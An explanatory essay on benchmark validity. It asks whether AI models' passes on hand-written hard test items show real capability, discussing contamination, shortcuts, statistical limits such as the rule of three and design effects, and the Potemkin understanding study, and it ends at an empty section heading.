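# Whether passing hand-written hard examples shows robustness on the underlying capability

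## What hard hand-written tests are and what a pass is taken to show

Researchers mainly use benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with known answers, to judge how well AI systems reason. People wrote many of these questions by hand to be hard for machines. A famous example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," where the system has to work out what "it" refers to.

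The systems tested today are mostly large language models, programs that learn from a vast amount of text how to produce more of it. When such a model answers "the trophy", people usually conclude that it can reason about sizes and containers, or about everyday situations in general. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012), which includes the trophy question, considers an even stronger conclusion, that anything able to answer a series of such questions is very probably thinking, in the full sense of the word. It settles for the weaker claim that the system is behaving in a way that people would call thinking if a person did it. Even this claim goes well beyond the questions on the list, and whether it holds depends on how the model came by its answers.

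### How people make these tests

A hand-written item is a test question that a person composed to be hard for machines, rather than one generated by a program or drawn at random from a larger set. The practice is common: *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found newly handcrafted items in 43.3 per cent of them, a larger share than for any other source of items.

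Some tests use questions that people find easy. Levesque and his co-authors wanted questions whose answers would be obvious to an untrained adult, and *BrainBench* (2026) consists of 100 commonsense questions of a similar kind. Other tests use questions that only a specialist can answer. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues gathered questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best ones.

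Test makers often use existing models to help select examples. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first had to try each question on several leading models. It went forward only if the models failed or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers, and the public test has 2,500. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar in 30 languages, kept sentences written by linguists that at least two of five models had misjudged. Test makers filter this way because of saturation, which occurs when the best models score so close to a test's maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

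The items left after filtering are typical of what a certain group of models got wrong at a certain time, and perhaps of nothing else. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores at launch were partly by design, and *M-GATE* describes its items as the difficult end of grammar rather than everyday usage. So a score on such a test, high or low, doesn't measure how often a model solves ordinary problems of the same kind.

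### The class behind the items

Few people care about the 2,500 questions for their own sake. Bean and colleagues describe a test's items as, in effect, a sample from a much larger set of questions that its makers could have used. That larger set, the full range of problems the items were meant to sample, is the reasoning class. You can't tell from an item alone which class it samples. The trophy question could sample pronoun puzzles or common sense in general, and a pass means something quite different in each case.

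Whether the sample serves its purpose is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) draw on the theory of psychological testing to argue that a score by itself concerns one dataset and one task, and that every larger conclusion needs added assumptions. They divide the inference into three stages, each of which needs its own evidence. The first goes from the test items to unseen items drawn in the same way, the second to other tests of the same ability, and the third to the ability in the abstract.

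"Robust" can mean two things here. In an invented test item, Lena holds a colander over a bowl, pours in lentils that are smaller than its holes, and then carries the colander to the sink. The question is where the lentils are, and the answer is in the bowl. Wording robustness is giving the same answer when someone rephrases the question without changing its meaning, say by calling the colander a strainer or mentioning the bowl first. Class robustness is solving problems across the reasoning class, including ones unlike the published items. If the class is keeping track of things as people pour, tip and carry them, it also includes working out how much water is left in a bucket after Sam empties a full jug into it, pours half the water back, and then knocks the jug over.

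A model can have wording robustness without class robustness. If training has led it to strongly associate colanders, holes and bowls with the answer "the bowl", it will get every paraphrase right but may still fail the question about Sam's bucket. It will also answer "the bowl" when the lentils are too large to fall through, which makes that answer wrong. An altered item is a published question with a change either in its wording alone or in a detail that changes the right answer, and a result on altered items means little unless we know which kind of change the researchers made.

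### Where a model's answers come from

A model gets most of its abilities in pre-training. Developers have it predict each next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, which steers the model towards particular tasks.

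The traditional safeguard against mistaking memory for skill is a held-out test set, made up of questions that nobody uses in training. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reduces the method to two rules: anything goes on the training data, and models are ranked on the test data. This separation is hard to maintain when models train on the internet, because the people running a test neither know nor control what a model has been trained on. Partly for this reason, Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions alongside its public one. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably been overfitted to the public ones.

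Interpreting a score also requires knowing the chance level, which is what blind guessing would earn. Chance level is 50 per cent with two options, 20 per cent with five, and close to zero when the model must write out an exact answer. A score of 55 per cent is only slightly above chance in the first format but far above it in the other two.

### Five explanations of a pass

Exposure is any way that a test's items, or similar material, shape a model's training. It can happen through carelessness or deliberate preparation, or simply because the web is full of puzzles. If a model passes a published test made up of questions like the one about Lena, there are at least five possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

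The model may be competent across the class, finding the lentils by the same means as the water in Sam's bucket. If so, it should also succeed on fresh items, which are new questions written to the same recipe as the published test after the models' training had ended. It should succeed, too, on tests that other people built in other formats. Success on those tests is stronger evidence of competence, because none of the rival explanations predicts success that far from the published items.

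Or the model may be recalling an exact leak, a test item that appears word for word in its training data. For example, a puzzle forum may have posted Lena's question with the answer, and the forum's pages may have been used in pre-training. Such a model does well on published items but worse on new ones, and if someone swaps the lentils for chickpeas too big for the holes, it still answers "the bowl". A text search can check for the leak directly if the training data are open. For closed data, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, searches the web instead for exact or near-exact copies of an item. A match shows only that the model could have memorised the item.

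The training data may never mention Lena but still contain a worked puzzle about sand, a fishing net and a bucket. A text search would miss this semantic duplicate, a training example that differs in wording from a test item but teaches how to solve it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Practice on duplicates can also help with items that have no duplicate, so a good result on fresh items doesn't rule out this kind of contamination. The sign of it is shallow generalisation, a gain that reaches unseen items of the same test but not related tests. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a control test from the same field beside the main one, and choosing a control on which the model already scores well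 above chance. If the model can barely do the control at all, a flat score on it is little evidence that the gain is shallow.

Developers can also prepare for a test on purpose. One who wants a high score on the container puzzles might have a program write fifty thousand more in the same format. This is benchmark-specific optimisation, which means training on material made to resemble a test without using the test's own items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study a broader family of practices that use knowledge of the test's tasks during training. They say these practices are not malpractice, but the practices do make comparisons between models misleading. Hardt compares the problem to a weaker student who prepared better for the exam, and he proposes fine-tuning every model on the same practice material before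 testing. If a model's lead then disappears, the lead came from preparation.

Scores alone will rarely distinguish deliberate preparation for a test from practice on semantic duplicates, since both help on fresh items and both may fail to help on related tests. The two also overlap, because among fifty thousand puzzles a few will match test items by accident. The training records are a better guide. Duplicates appear there as counterparts to particular test items, while deliberate preparation appears as a large amount of material in the test's format, most of which matches no particular item.

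The remaining explanation, which requires no prior exposure, is that the items may contain a shortcut, a cue that leads to the right answer without the reasoning. Suppose the correct option in the container test is always the longest, and the model picks the longest option. Fresh items from the same writer would probably have the same flaw, so they would not expose the shortcut. The direct check is to give the model the options without the question. If it still beats chance, it cannot be doing so by tracking what is in the containers.

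Balepur and colleagues point out that this check needs care. Given only the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. It might also guess that the question was about recycling and answer that, which is close to doing the task. They therefore have the model guess the missing question, and count a shortcut only when the guess is wrong. A model that had memorised the item might also recognise it from the options, so this check should be paired with a search for leaked test items. The question can also contain cues. Levesque and colleagues warn against asking what "it" refers to when a racecar zooms by a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since people often write about racecars and speed together.

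### A failure is ambiguous too

Suppose Lena's question had left out the size of the holes. An ordinary colander holds lentils, so "at the sink" would be a sensible answer, but a model that gave it would lose the mark. A wrong answer to a badly written question doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill, misread the question, lacked knowledge the writer took for granted, or put a correct answer in the wrong format. Even if a model fails an "easy" question because it lacks the skill, that doesn't establish a gap between models and people without a human baseline. *BrainBench* lists the lack of a formal human baseline among its limitations.

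The official answer can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which had already gone through two rounds of human review, and found that the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them. Filtering by difficulty makes such errors more likely to survive, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong and the question is kept as a hard one. *ARCH-B* (2026), which generated its questions by program, allowed for this by treating questions that every screening model missed as possibly difficult, ambiguous or invalid, and having people check them.

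When an item's official answer is wrong, a pass also counts against the model, because the model has either made the same mistake as the writer or seen the answer before.

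## The statistical case for inferring a class from a sample of items

Suppose a model solves 200 container puzzles, all like the one about Lena's lentils, and we want to know how often it would fail on the rest of the reasoning class. Statistics gives a definite answer if someone drew the 200 puzzles at random from the whole class. Real tests depart from this condition in several ways, and we can often work out how much each departure weakens the inference.

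### Random draws and the rule of three

Let p be the share of problems in the class that the model would get wrong. The model passes one randomly drawn item with probability 1 − p, and n independent items in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a perfect score becomes. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only one time in twenty:

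(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. With 200 items, p is about 1.5 per cent.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Nobody seems to know who invented it, though *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Drug researchers use it when a trial has found no cases of a feared side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact version and warns against calling a treatment harmless because a small trial found no harm. The same warning applies to small tests of reasoning. Ten passes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent, and lowering that upper limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000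 passes without a failure. A single failure among the 200 puzzles would raise the limit from 1.5 to about 2.4 per cent.

Even in this favourable case, the limit applies only to the average over the class, so a model could still fail every problem of some rare kind. If 1 per cent of container puzzles involve siphons and the model fails only those, it still has a 13 per cent chance of a perfect score on 200 random puzzles, because the sample may include no siphons.

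The limit also covers only wrong answers, which are rarer than problems the model can't solve. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a trial reports no harm, how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. A two-option question doesn't test thoroughly for inability, because a model that guesses will be right half the time. If the model guesses on every problem it can't solve, a limit of 1.5 per cent on wrong answers becomes a limit of 3 per cent on those problems.

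Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that together justify inferring a rate from a score: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough items. A hand-written test can have enough items and still violate the other two conditions.

### Items that resemble one another

An author who needs 200 container puzzles probably won't have 200 different ideas. Suppose the author has 20 and writes each one up ten times with different names, vessels and contents. A model that can solve one of the ten colander puzzles can probably solve the other nine, so those nine add little evidence.

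Survey statisticians measure the loss with a quantity called the design effect. It depends on the size of the groups, m, and on the correlation between results within a group, ρ. The correlation is 0 if a failure on one colander puzzle has no bearing on the next, and 1 if the model always passes or fails all ten together. When m independent results are averaged, their random errors partly cancel. When the results are correlated, each one shares some of its error with the m − 1 others in its group, and the variance of the average grows by a factor of

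1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 200 items carry about as much information as 36 independent ones (200/5.5). Putting 36 into the rule of three raises the limit from 1.5 to about 8 per cent.

Writing more puzzles on the same 20 ideas hardly helps. With 100 versions of each idea, the test would have 2,000 items, equivalent to about 40 independent ones, and adding more versions would never raise that number above 40. Adding 20 new ideas with ten versions each would roughly double the equivalent number of independent items, from 36 to 73.

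The 8 per cent is an approximation, because the design effect describes the spread of scores, not the chance of a perfect one. If each idea has its own failure rate and those rates follow a beta distribution, the same correlation gives a limit of about 5 per cent. If the model either passes or fails all the puzzles that share an idea, the test amounts to 20 items and the limit is 14 per cent. A perfect score doesn't show which of these applies, because the correlation can't be estimated without failures. It has to be estimated from other models that got some of the puzzles wrong, and the new model's failures may group differently.

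Hand-written tests often come from a few people. Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge, wrote most of its online collection of items in a month, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). His items cover many subjects, from stage pillars to college fees, so they are not variants of one puzzle. But they all still reflect what one person finds obvious and easy to phrase.

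### Items that someone chose

The design effect corrects for similarity among items chosen by random sampling, but hand-written items aren't chosen that way. An author thinks of some problems and not others, discards the ones that read badly, and stops when there are enough. We can't infer an upper limit on the failure rate from a perfect score on these items, because nobody knows how likely any given problem in the class was to be included.

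An author's choice of items can change a score substantially. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) had three people search the 273 standard Winograd questions for ones that word association could solve. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the question is what "it" refers to in "I have to get it repaired". Repairs are associated more with roofs than with trees. The annotators agreed on 37 such questions. The best system in the study, a version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, got 91.9 per cent of those right and 65.7 per cent of the clearly non-associative ones, for 69.2 per cent overall. Had half the questions been associative, it would have scored about 79 per cent. Neither overall score is the true rate for pronoun puzzles, since nobody has established the true mix.

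Psychologists have argued about this problem for fifty years. An experimenter might time 50 people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and find that they read the nouns faster. A conventional analysis treats the people as a random effect, meaning a sample from a larger population, and tests whether the difference would probably recur with 50 others. It treats the words as a fixed effect, as if these 40 were the only words of interest, although the published conclusion will be about nouns and verbs in general. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". He said that "almost everyone" in language research was making it, as quoted in the Dutch journal *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing*.

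The mistake can be large. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, the conventional tests gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, so a test designed to err 5 per cent of the time could err half the time. Clark's remedy was to treat words as a random effect too. But Forster and Dickinson also found that the corrected tests are very conservative when items differ little from one another, so they will miss some real effects.

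More participants don't make up for a shortage of items. Mitterer (2022) raised this problem in *A “names-as-fixed-effect fallacy” in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, about a study that emailed more than 250,000 people and found that recipients were less likely to answer senders with names associated with a Black identity. The large sample allowed a precise estimate for the ten names the study used, but Mitterer wanted an analysis that also accounted for variation between names. The equivalent in AI is to run a model ten times on the same 200 questions and report a narrow margin of error that covers the model's randomness but not the variation between questions.

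Clark's critics replied that good experimental design can remove much of the problem. Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with `the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, point to matching, which pairs the items in one condition with similar items in the other, and to counterbalancing, which rotates the same items through both conditions. Differences between items then largely cancel out, and a separate analysis by item becomes unnecessary. For AI, this is a good defence of comparisons, because two models that answer the same 200 questions face equally hard lists. It doesn't support a claim about how often one model fails across a class, because there is no second condition to cancel out the differences between items. Even a comparison may not hold for new items if the better model's whole lead comes from a dozen questions. *A further look at the "the language-as-fixed-effect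 fallacy"*, a later review, discusses the corresponding case in psychology, where only some of the items show the effect.

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni widened the complaint in *The generalizability crisis*. Yarkoni argues that researchers routinely allow for variation between people but not between stimuli, tasks or research sites, even though they plainly mean their conclusions to hold for all of these. They therefore make sweeping verbal claims that their statistics don't support. The same argument applies to the question format of an AI test, which somebody also chose. A set of 200 multiple-choice puzzles covers only one format, and a claim about reasoning in general needs evidence from several.

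*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), one of 38 published commentaries on Yarkoni's article, objects that nobody can define the full set of ways to measure a psychological concept, so it makes no sense to demand a sample from it. This objection fails for some kinds of reasoning. Logicians can list all 256 traditional forms of the syllogism, the two-premise argument of the type "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C", and a test maker could draw from that list at random. Common sense has no such list, so there the objection looks right to me in substance. But a failure rate has to be a percentage of some defined class, so without one, nobody can read the 1.5 per cent as a failure rate for common sense.

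The commentary favors older methods, which treat a general claim as a hypothesis and look for evidence that would confirm or refute it. For this purpose, the items must be ones that a model without the ability would probably fail, but they needn't be a random sample. A clever author can sometimes write such items.

### Items kept because earlier models failed them

One way to look for such items is to filter candidates by how well existing models do on them, as Humanity's Last Exam did. This produces hard tests, but it also distorts the scores that later models get on them.

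Suppose a model attempts 1,000 candidate puzzles. It always fails 60 of them, slips one time in ten on another 400, and always solves the remaining 540. On a single run it will miss about 100, made up of the 60 it can't do and 40 slips. The test maker publishes those 100 as a new test, on which the model's score is zero by construction. On a second run, the same model will pass about 36 of the 100, because most of the slips won't recur. Its score will rise from 0 to 36 per cent with no change in the model. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Requiring several models to fail each item removes most of the slips, but it keeps the weaknesses the models share and questions whose official answer is wrong.

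The filter also removes the 900 puzzles that the old model solved, so a successor's score depends only on the 100 that remain. A successor that solves 90 of these scores 90 per cent on the published test, whether or not it has become worse at the puzzles that were removed. If it still solves all 900 of those, it would solve 990 of the original 1,000. If it now fails a fifth of them, it would solve 810, fewer than the old model's 900.

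Filtering removes only the shortcuts that the filtering model was able to use. SWAG, a test in which the system picks the most plausible next sentence from four, was filtered in this way. Its makers generated wrong endings by machine and selected ones that a program could not tell from human writing. Trichelair and colleagues then gave BERT, a newer language model from Google, the four endings without the preceding sentence. BERT chose correctly 70.0 per cent of the time, compared with 80.9 per cent when given the full question and 25 per cent expected by chance. It could therefore achieve about four fifths of its advantage over guessing without the context. BERT, the stronger model, had found patterns that the filter missed, and the next model may find patterns in tests filtered with today's models.

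### Exposure as a likelihood ratio

The rule of three assumes that test data are independent of the model, so it doesn't account for exposure to the test items. Bayes' rule can account for it by comparing how probable a pass is under rival explanations, such as exposure and capability.

Suppose a competent model would pass a certain test with probability 0.95, and an incompetent one with probability 0.05. A pass is then 19 times as likely from a competent model, so it multiplies the odds of competence by 19. Someone who initially gave the model a one in four chance of being competent, or odds of 1 to 3, should now put the odds at 19 to 3, which is a probability of about 86 per cent.

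If the test has leaked into the training data, and an incompetent model with that training would pass with probability 0.90, the ratio falls to 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. The same person should then raise their estimate only from 25 per cent to 26. The model's answers are the same in both cases, and the update is smaller only because an incompetent model would be more likely to pass.

Usually nobody outside the developer knows whether exposure happened. The probability that an incompetent model passes is then an average of 0.90 and 0.05, weighted by how likely exposure is:

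| Chance that the model was exposed | Chance that an incompetent model passes | A pass multiplies the odds by | Belief in competence, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 19 | 86% |
| 10% | 0.135 | 7.0 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.475 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 1.06 | 26% |

The multiplier falls fastest when the chance of exposure first rises above zero. A one in ten chance cuts it from 19 to 7. Evidence that makes exposure very unlikely, such as proof that the items are new, can therefore strengthen the case more than a higher score would.

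Passes on individual questions are not independent evidence, because exposure tends to arrive for a whole test at once, when a web page with all the questions and answers enters the training data. After the first few suspicious passes, the rest are expected. If each of 200 questions separately multiplied the odds by 1.06, together they would multiply them by tens of thousands, which would overstate the evidence. For this reason, "pass" in this example means passing the test as a whole.

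The figures 0.95, 0.05 and 0.90 are only illustrative. In practice, the first is the easiest to defend, and people argue about the chance that an incompetent model passes. Exposure raises that chance, and so do shortcuts in the wording and, on a small enough test, luck.

### How many items are enough

Trichelair and colleagues criticised the Winograd Schema Challenge partly because luck can raise a system's score. A system that flips a coin for each of the 273 questions has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of scoring above 55 per cent. With ten such systems, the chance that at least one does so is 37 per cent. This worried them because the test came with no separate questions for tuning. A developer who tried ten versions of a system could only choose between them by their scores on the test itself, and might publish a version that scored highest by luck.

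This was a fair complaint about some results of the time. Two language models in their study scored 54.6 and 55.7 per cent. But the complaint does not apply to high scores. Someone flipping a coin has only a few chances in a million of reaching the 63.7 per cent that a combination of 14 language models achieved, and no realistic number of attempts would produce a score of 90.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's original designers, reject this complaint. They say they never meant the questions for training or tuning, because there is no point in teaching a program to solve Winograd schemas specifically. On size, they compare the test with an election poll. A pollster who expects a result between 40 and 60 per cent and wants to be within two or three points needs more than 100 voters. The Winograd test only had to separate people, who score around 95 per cent, from the AI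 systems of 2011, which scored little better than 50. By their estimate, a system with 95 per cent accuracy would have around a one in 10³⁶ chance of scoring as low as 50 out of 100. They loosely describe this as the chance that a system with that score has a true accuracy of 95 per cent.

The argument also works in the direction that matters for a pass. A coin-flipper would score 95 or more out of 100 less than once in 10²² attempts. Correlation between items would weaken these figures, but they are so extreme that even a design effect of 5 would leave 20 effective questions, and a coin gets 19 or more of 20 right about once in 50,000 tries. On the narrow matter of whether a system can resolve pronouns in sentences of this kind better than by guessing, Kocijan and colleagues are right that 100 questions are plenty. (They wouldn't be enough to rank two systems with true accuracies of 93 and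 95 per cent, which is closer to the pollster's problem.)

But the designers wanted the test to stand for common sense, and the same authors concede that a hundred or so schemas are unlikely to cover or even touch many of the domains that an intelligent agent should know about.

A random sample can reveal broad weakness without covering every domain. If someone could draw 100 problems at random from all of common sense, a system that couldn't solve problems in most domains would fail most of the 100, however many domains there were. The Winograd items aren't such a sample, because each has to be a short text with two possible referents for a pronoun, and changing a word or two has to reverse the answer while both versions still sound natural. A larger test built the same way would still leave out any knowledge that doesn't fit this format.

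The cost can be put in numbers. Say that the recipe can reach a share s of the problems in common sense, and that a perfect score limits the failure rate there to b. Nothing in the score limits failures on the other problems, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

s × b + (1 − s)

If the recipe covers a tenth of common sense, 200 passes on randomly drawn items of that recipe put an upper limit of 90.15 per cent on the failure rate across common sense as a whole. Ten thousand passes would lower it only to 90.003 per cent. Both figures assume the worst case, in which skill at pronouns has no connection with any other skill. A more optimistic figure requires evidence that the abilities are correlated in the system under test, and more pronoun questions can't provide that evidence.

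## When a few questions suffice: understanding in people and in models

A teacher who watches a pupil solve twelve well-chosen problems on adding fractions will usually conclude that the pupil can add fractions, even though twelve correct answers out of twelve are statistically consistent with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent. The teacher is relying on knowledge of how pupils go wrong, which the statistics leave out.

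Pupils who can't add fractions tend to make one of a few mistakes. Some add the numerators and add the denominators, so that a half plus a third makes two fifths. They get nearly every sum wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to catch them. Another question catches pupils who find a common denominator but forget to adjust the numerators. If the questions rule out every mistake that pupils actually make, a pupil who passes must understand.

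Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalized this reasoning in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* and asked whether it also applies to language models.

### Keystone sets

Their framework starts with a concept, such as the haiku, and the set X of all pieces of text that are relevant to it, including poems and proposed definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation a person might hold, which means f\* and all the human misunderstandings. F_l is the corresponding set for language models.

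Nobody can check that f equals f\* on every text in X. For people, it is enough to check a keystone set of texts, S, chosen so that any interpretation in F_h that is correct on every text in S must be f\*. S is also minimal, so this would no longer hold if any text were removed.

Mancoridis and colleagues define a haiku as a poem with three lines of five, seven and five syllables, and they imagine a person who believes the pattern is 5-8-5. Suppose that people make only two other mistakes, which are to accept any three-line poem and to accept any poem of 17 syllables. Here is how each person would judge four poems:

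| What the person accepts as a haiku | A: three lines, 5-7-5 | B: three lines, 5-8-5 | C: three lines, 4-4-4 | D: two lines, 17 syllables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines of 5-7-5 (correct) | yes | no | no | no |
| Three lines of 5-8-5 | no | yes | no | no |
| Any three lines | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Any 17 syllables | yes | no | no | yes |

People who think the pattern is 5-8-5 would accept poem B, as would people who accept any three lines. People who only check for 17 syllables in total would accept poem D. A person who rejects both poems must hold the correct interpretation, so B and D form a keystone set, and we can predict from those two answers how that person would judge every other poem.

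But a program that answers "no" to everything would also reject B and D, along with every real haiku. The two questions work for people only because, in this example, no person believes that nothing is a haiku.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages. A model has it when its interpretation agrees with f\* on a whole keystone set but differs somewhere else. In their opening example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when asked to write in one, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

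### When a human exam is valid for a model

Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are a valid test of models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models and people can misunderstand a concept in exactly the same ways. It is enough for F_l to be contained in F_h, so that every misunderstanding a model can have is one that some person can have, even if people can also make mistakes that models can't. Any model's interpretation is then in F_h, so if the model answers all of S correctly, its interpretation must be f\* by the definition of a keystone set.

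Even containment is a stronger condition than the test needs. A model that accepted every text as a haiku would have a misunderstanding that no person has, but the test would still reveal it because the model would misclassify poem B. The test fails only if F_l contains a wrong interpretation that gives correct answers on all of S.

Exposure creates interpretations of exactly this kind. Let P be the set of published questions, and let g be whatever rule the model uses on questions it has never seen. A model that has memorised the published answers has the interpretation

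m(x) = f\*(x) if x is in P, and g(x) otherwise

If S has been published, this model passes no matter how well the authors chose the questions or how bad g is. A longer published test doesn't help once the model has memorised that as well. People can also memorise answers, which is one reason examiners write new papers each year.

Fresh questions restore some of the argument's force, because the model has to answer them with g. If g is equivalent to a coin toss, it will get two fresh yes-or-no questions right a quarter of the time and ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Training on semantic duplicates can produce a more problematic g that is right on questions very similar to the published ones and wrong on less similar ones.

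As Mancoridis and colleagues note, a model's score on one random sample of exam questions should still predict its score on another. But people usually care about other tasks, and predicting performance on those from the exam score requires a separate assumption that the model has no potemkins.

### How often models define a concept and then misuse it

To test that assumption, Mancoridis and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. They themselves graded the definitions and accepted 94.2 per cent.

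The researchers then tested whether models could use the concepts they had correctly defined. In classification, a model judged whether an example fit the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme. In generation, it wrote an instance that met extra conditions, and in editing, it changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. For the literary classification tasks, the researchers wrote some examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training had ended, so leaks of these exact examples into the training data are unlikely to explain those results.

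The published failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would get half of them right, and the researchers doubled the error rate to make a score of 1 correspond to guessing. Models therefore misjudged about 27.5 per cent of the classification examples. The researchers didn't double the other two rates, so models failed 40 per cent of the generation and editing tasks. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reasonably criticises the doubling as confusing. But it halves all three rates to undo it, which understates the failures in generation and editing.

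Failure rates varied widely by subject. On generation, the mean across the seven models was about 71 per cent in game theory, 40 per cent in literature and 16 per cent in psychology. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game-theory generation task, although with one response per concept this means at most nine failures. Some of these tasks are hard for reasons other than the concept. One requires a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which no player can gain without another losing). An economist who fully understood the concept might still need several attempts on paper to construct such a game.

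The psychology classifications have a different weakness, which is that a majority vote decided the correct answers. Three psychologists judged whether each of 40 posts showed a particular bias. The posts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A psychologist who was outvoted would have been marked wrong, but we wouldn't normally conclude that the psychologist didn't understand the bias. Models misjudged 31 to 41 per cent of these cases. In game theory, where a classification can be proved right or wrong, DeepSeek-R1 misjudged only 9 per cent.

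I think the formal framework is also too strict about slips. One wrong answer makes f different from f\*, so by this standard a poet who miscounts a syllable once doesn't understand haiku. The same strictness affects a follow-up in which the researchers added several correct classifications to the definition in the keystone. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten more questions correctly. Longer keystones brought only modest gains, but a model that is right 90 per cent of the time will get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time.

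### Models as judges of their own answers

The second procedure needs no human graders. Mancoridis and colleagues began with a simpler test of what they call incoherence. They asked each of nine models to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether each example was an instance. The doubled disagreement rate was 0.22, so the models' later answers conflicted with their original labels on about 11 per cent of examples. The doubled rate ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

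The main procedure used questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five more questions on the same concept and answered them. It also wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer, because a judge that approved everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The model then graded the answers in fresh conversations. Its verdicts differed from the expected ones in 31 per cent of cases. Doubling this rate gives a score of 0.62 overall, and individual models ranged from 0.36 to 0.86.

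The researchers describe this rate as a lower bound on potemkins because the procedure misses wrong answers that the model approves. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection is wrong, and either error suggests a misunderstanding. In one case, Claude correctly identified second cousins on the original question. It then wrote a new question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. It later rejected this correct answer.

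The argument is weaker for the deliberately wrong answers. If a model tries to add an error but produces an answer that is still right, it will count as contradicting itself when it correctly approves that answer. This is a failure to follow an instruction and may have little to do with understanding the concept. If the bound holds at all, it applies to the 31 per cent rather than the doubled figure of 0.62, which isn't a share of anything.

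### Would people pass?

All of this assumes that a person who defines a concept correctly can also use it. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* rejects this, arguing that students often pass exams by memorising definitions and standard problems without understanding the material. It offers no data, but most teachers would recognise the complaint.

If it's right, correctly defining a concept isn't enough to show understanding even in people, and a model that defines a concept and then misuses it may be failing as people do. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this, saying that we might not trust a student who states the quadratic formula until we have seen the student apply it a few times. They also argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, and support this with examples they selected to illustrate it.

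The experiment had no human comparison group, which would have helped to settle this. The researchers could have asked people to define the 32 concepts and then given the same tasks to everyone whose definition was correct. The models' 27.5 per cent error rate would have been good evidence of a difference between F_l and F_h if those people had misclassified 5 per cent of the examples, but little evidence if they had misclassified 25 per cent. I share the LessWrong critique's guess that people would do better than models, but the size of the gap is unknown.

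The experiment still counts against treating a model's definition of a concept as evidence that the model can apply it. Whether people share this weakness matters for the theory about human and machine misunderstandings, but someone deciding whether to trust a model with a task only needs to know that the model has it.

### Newer models

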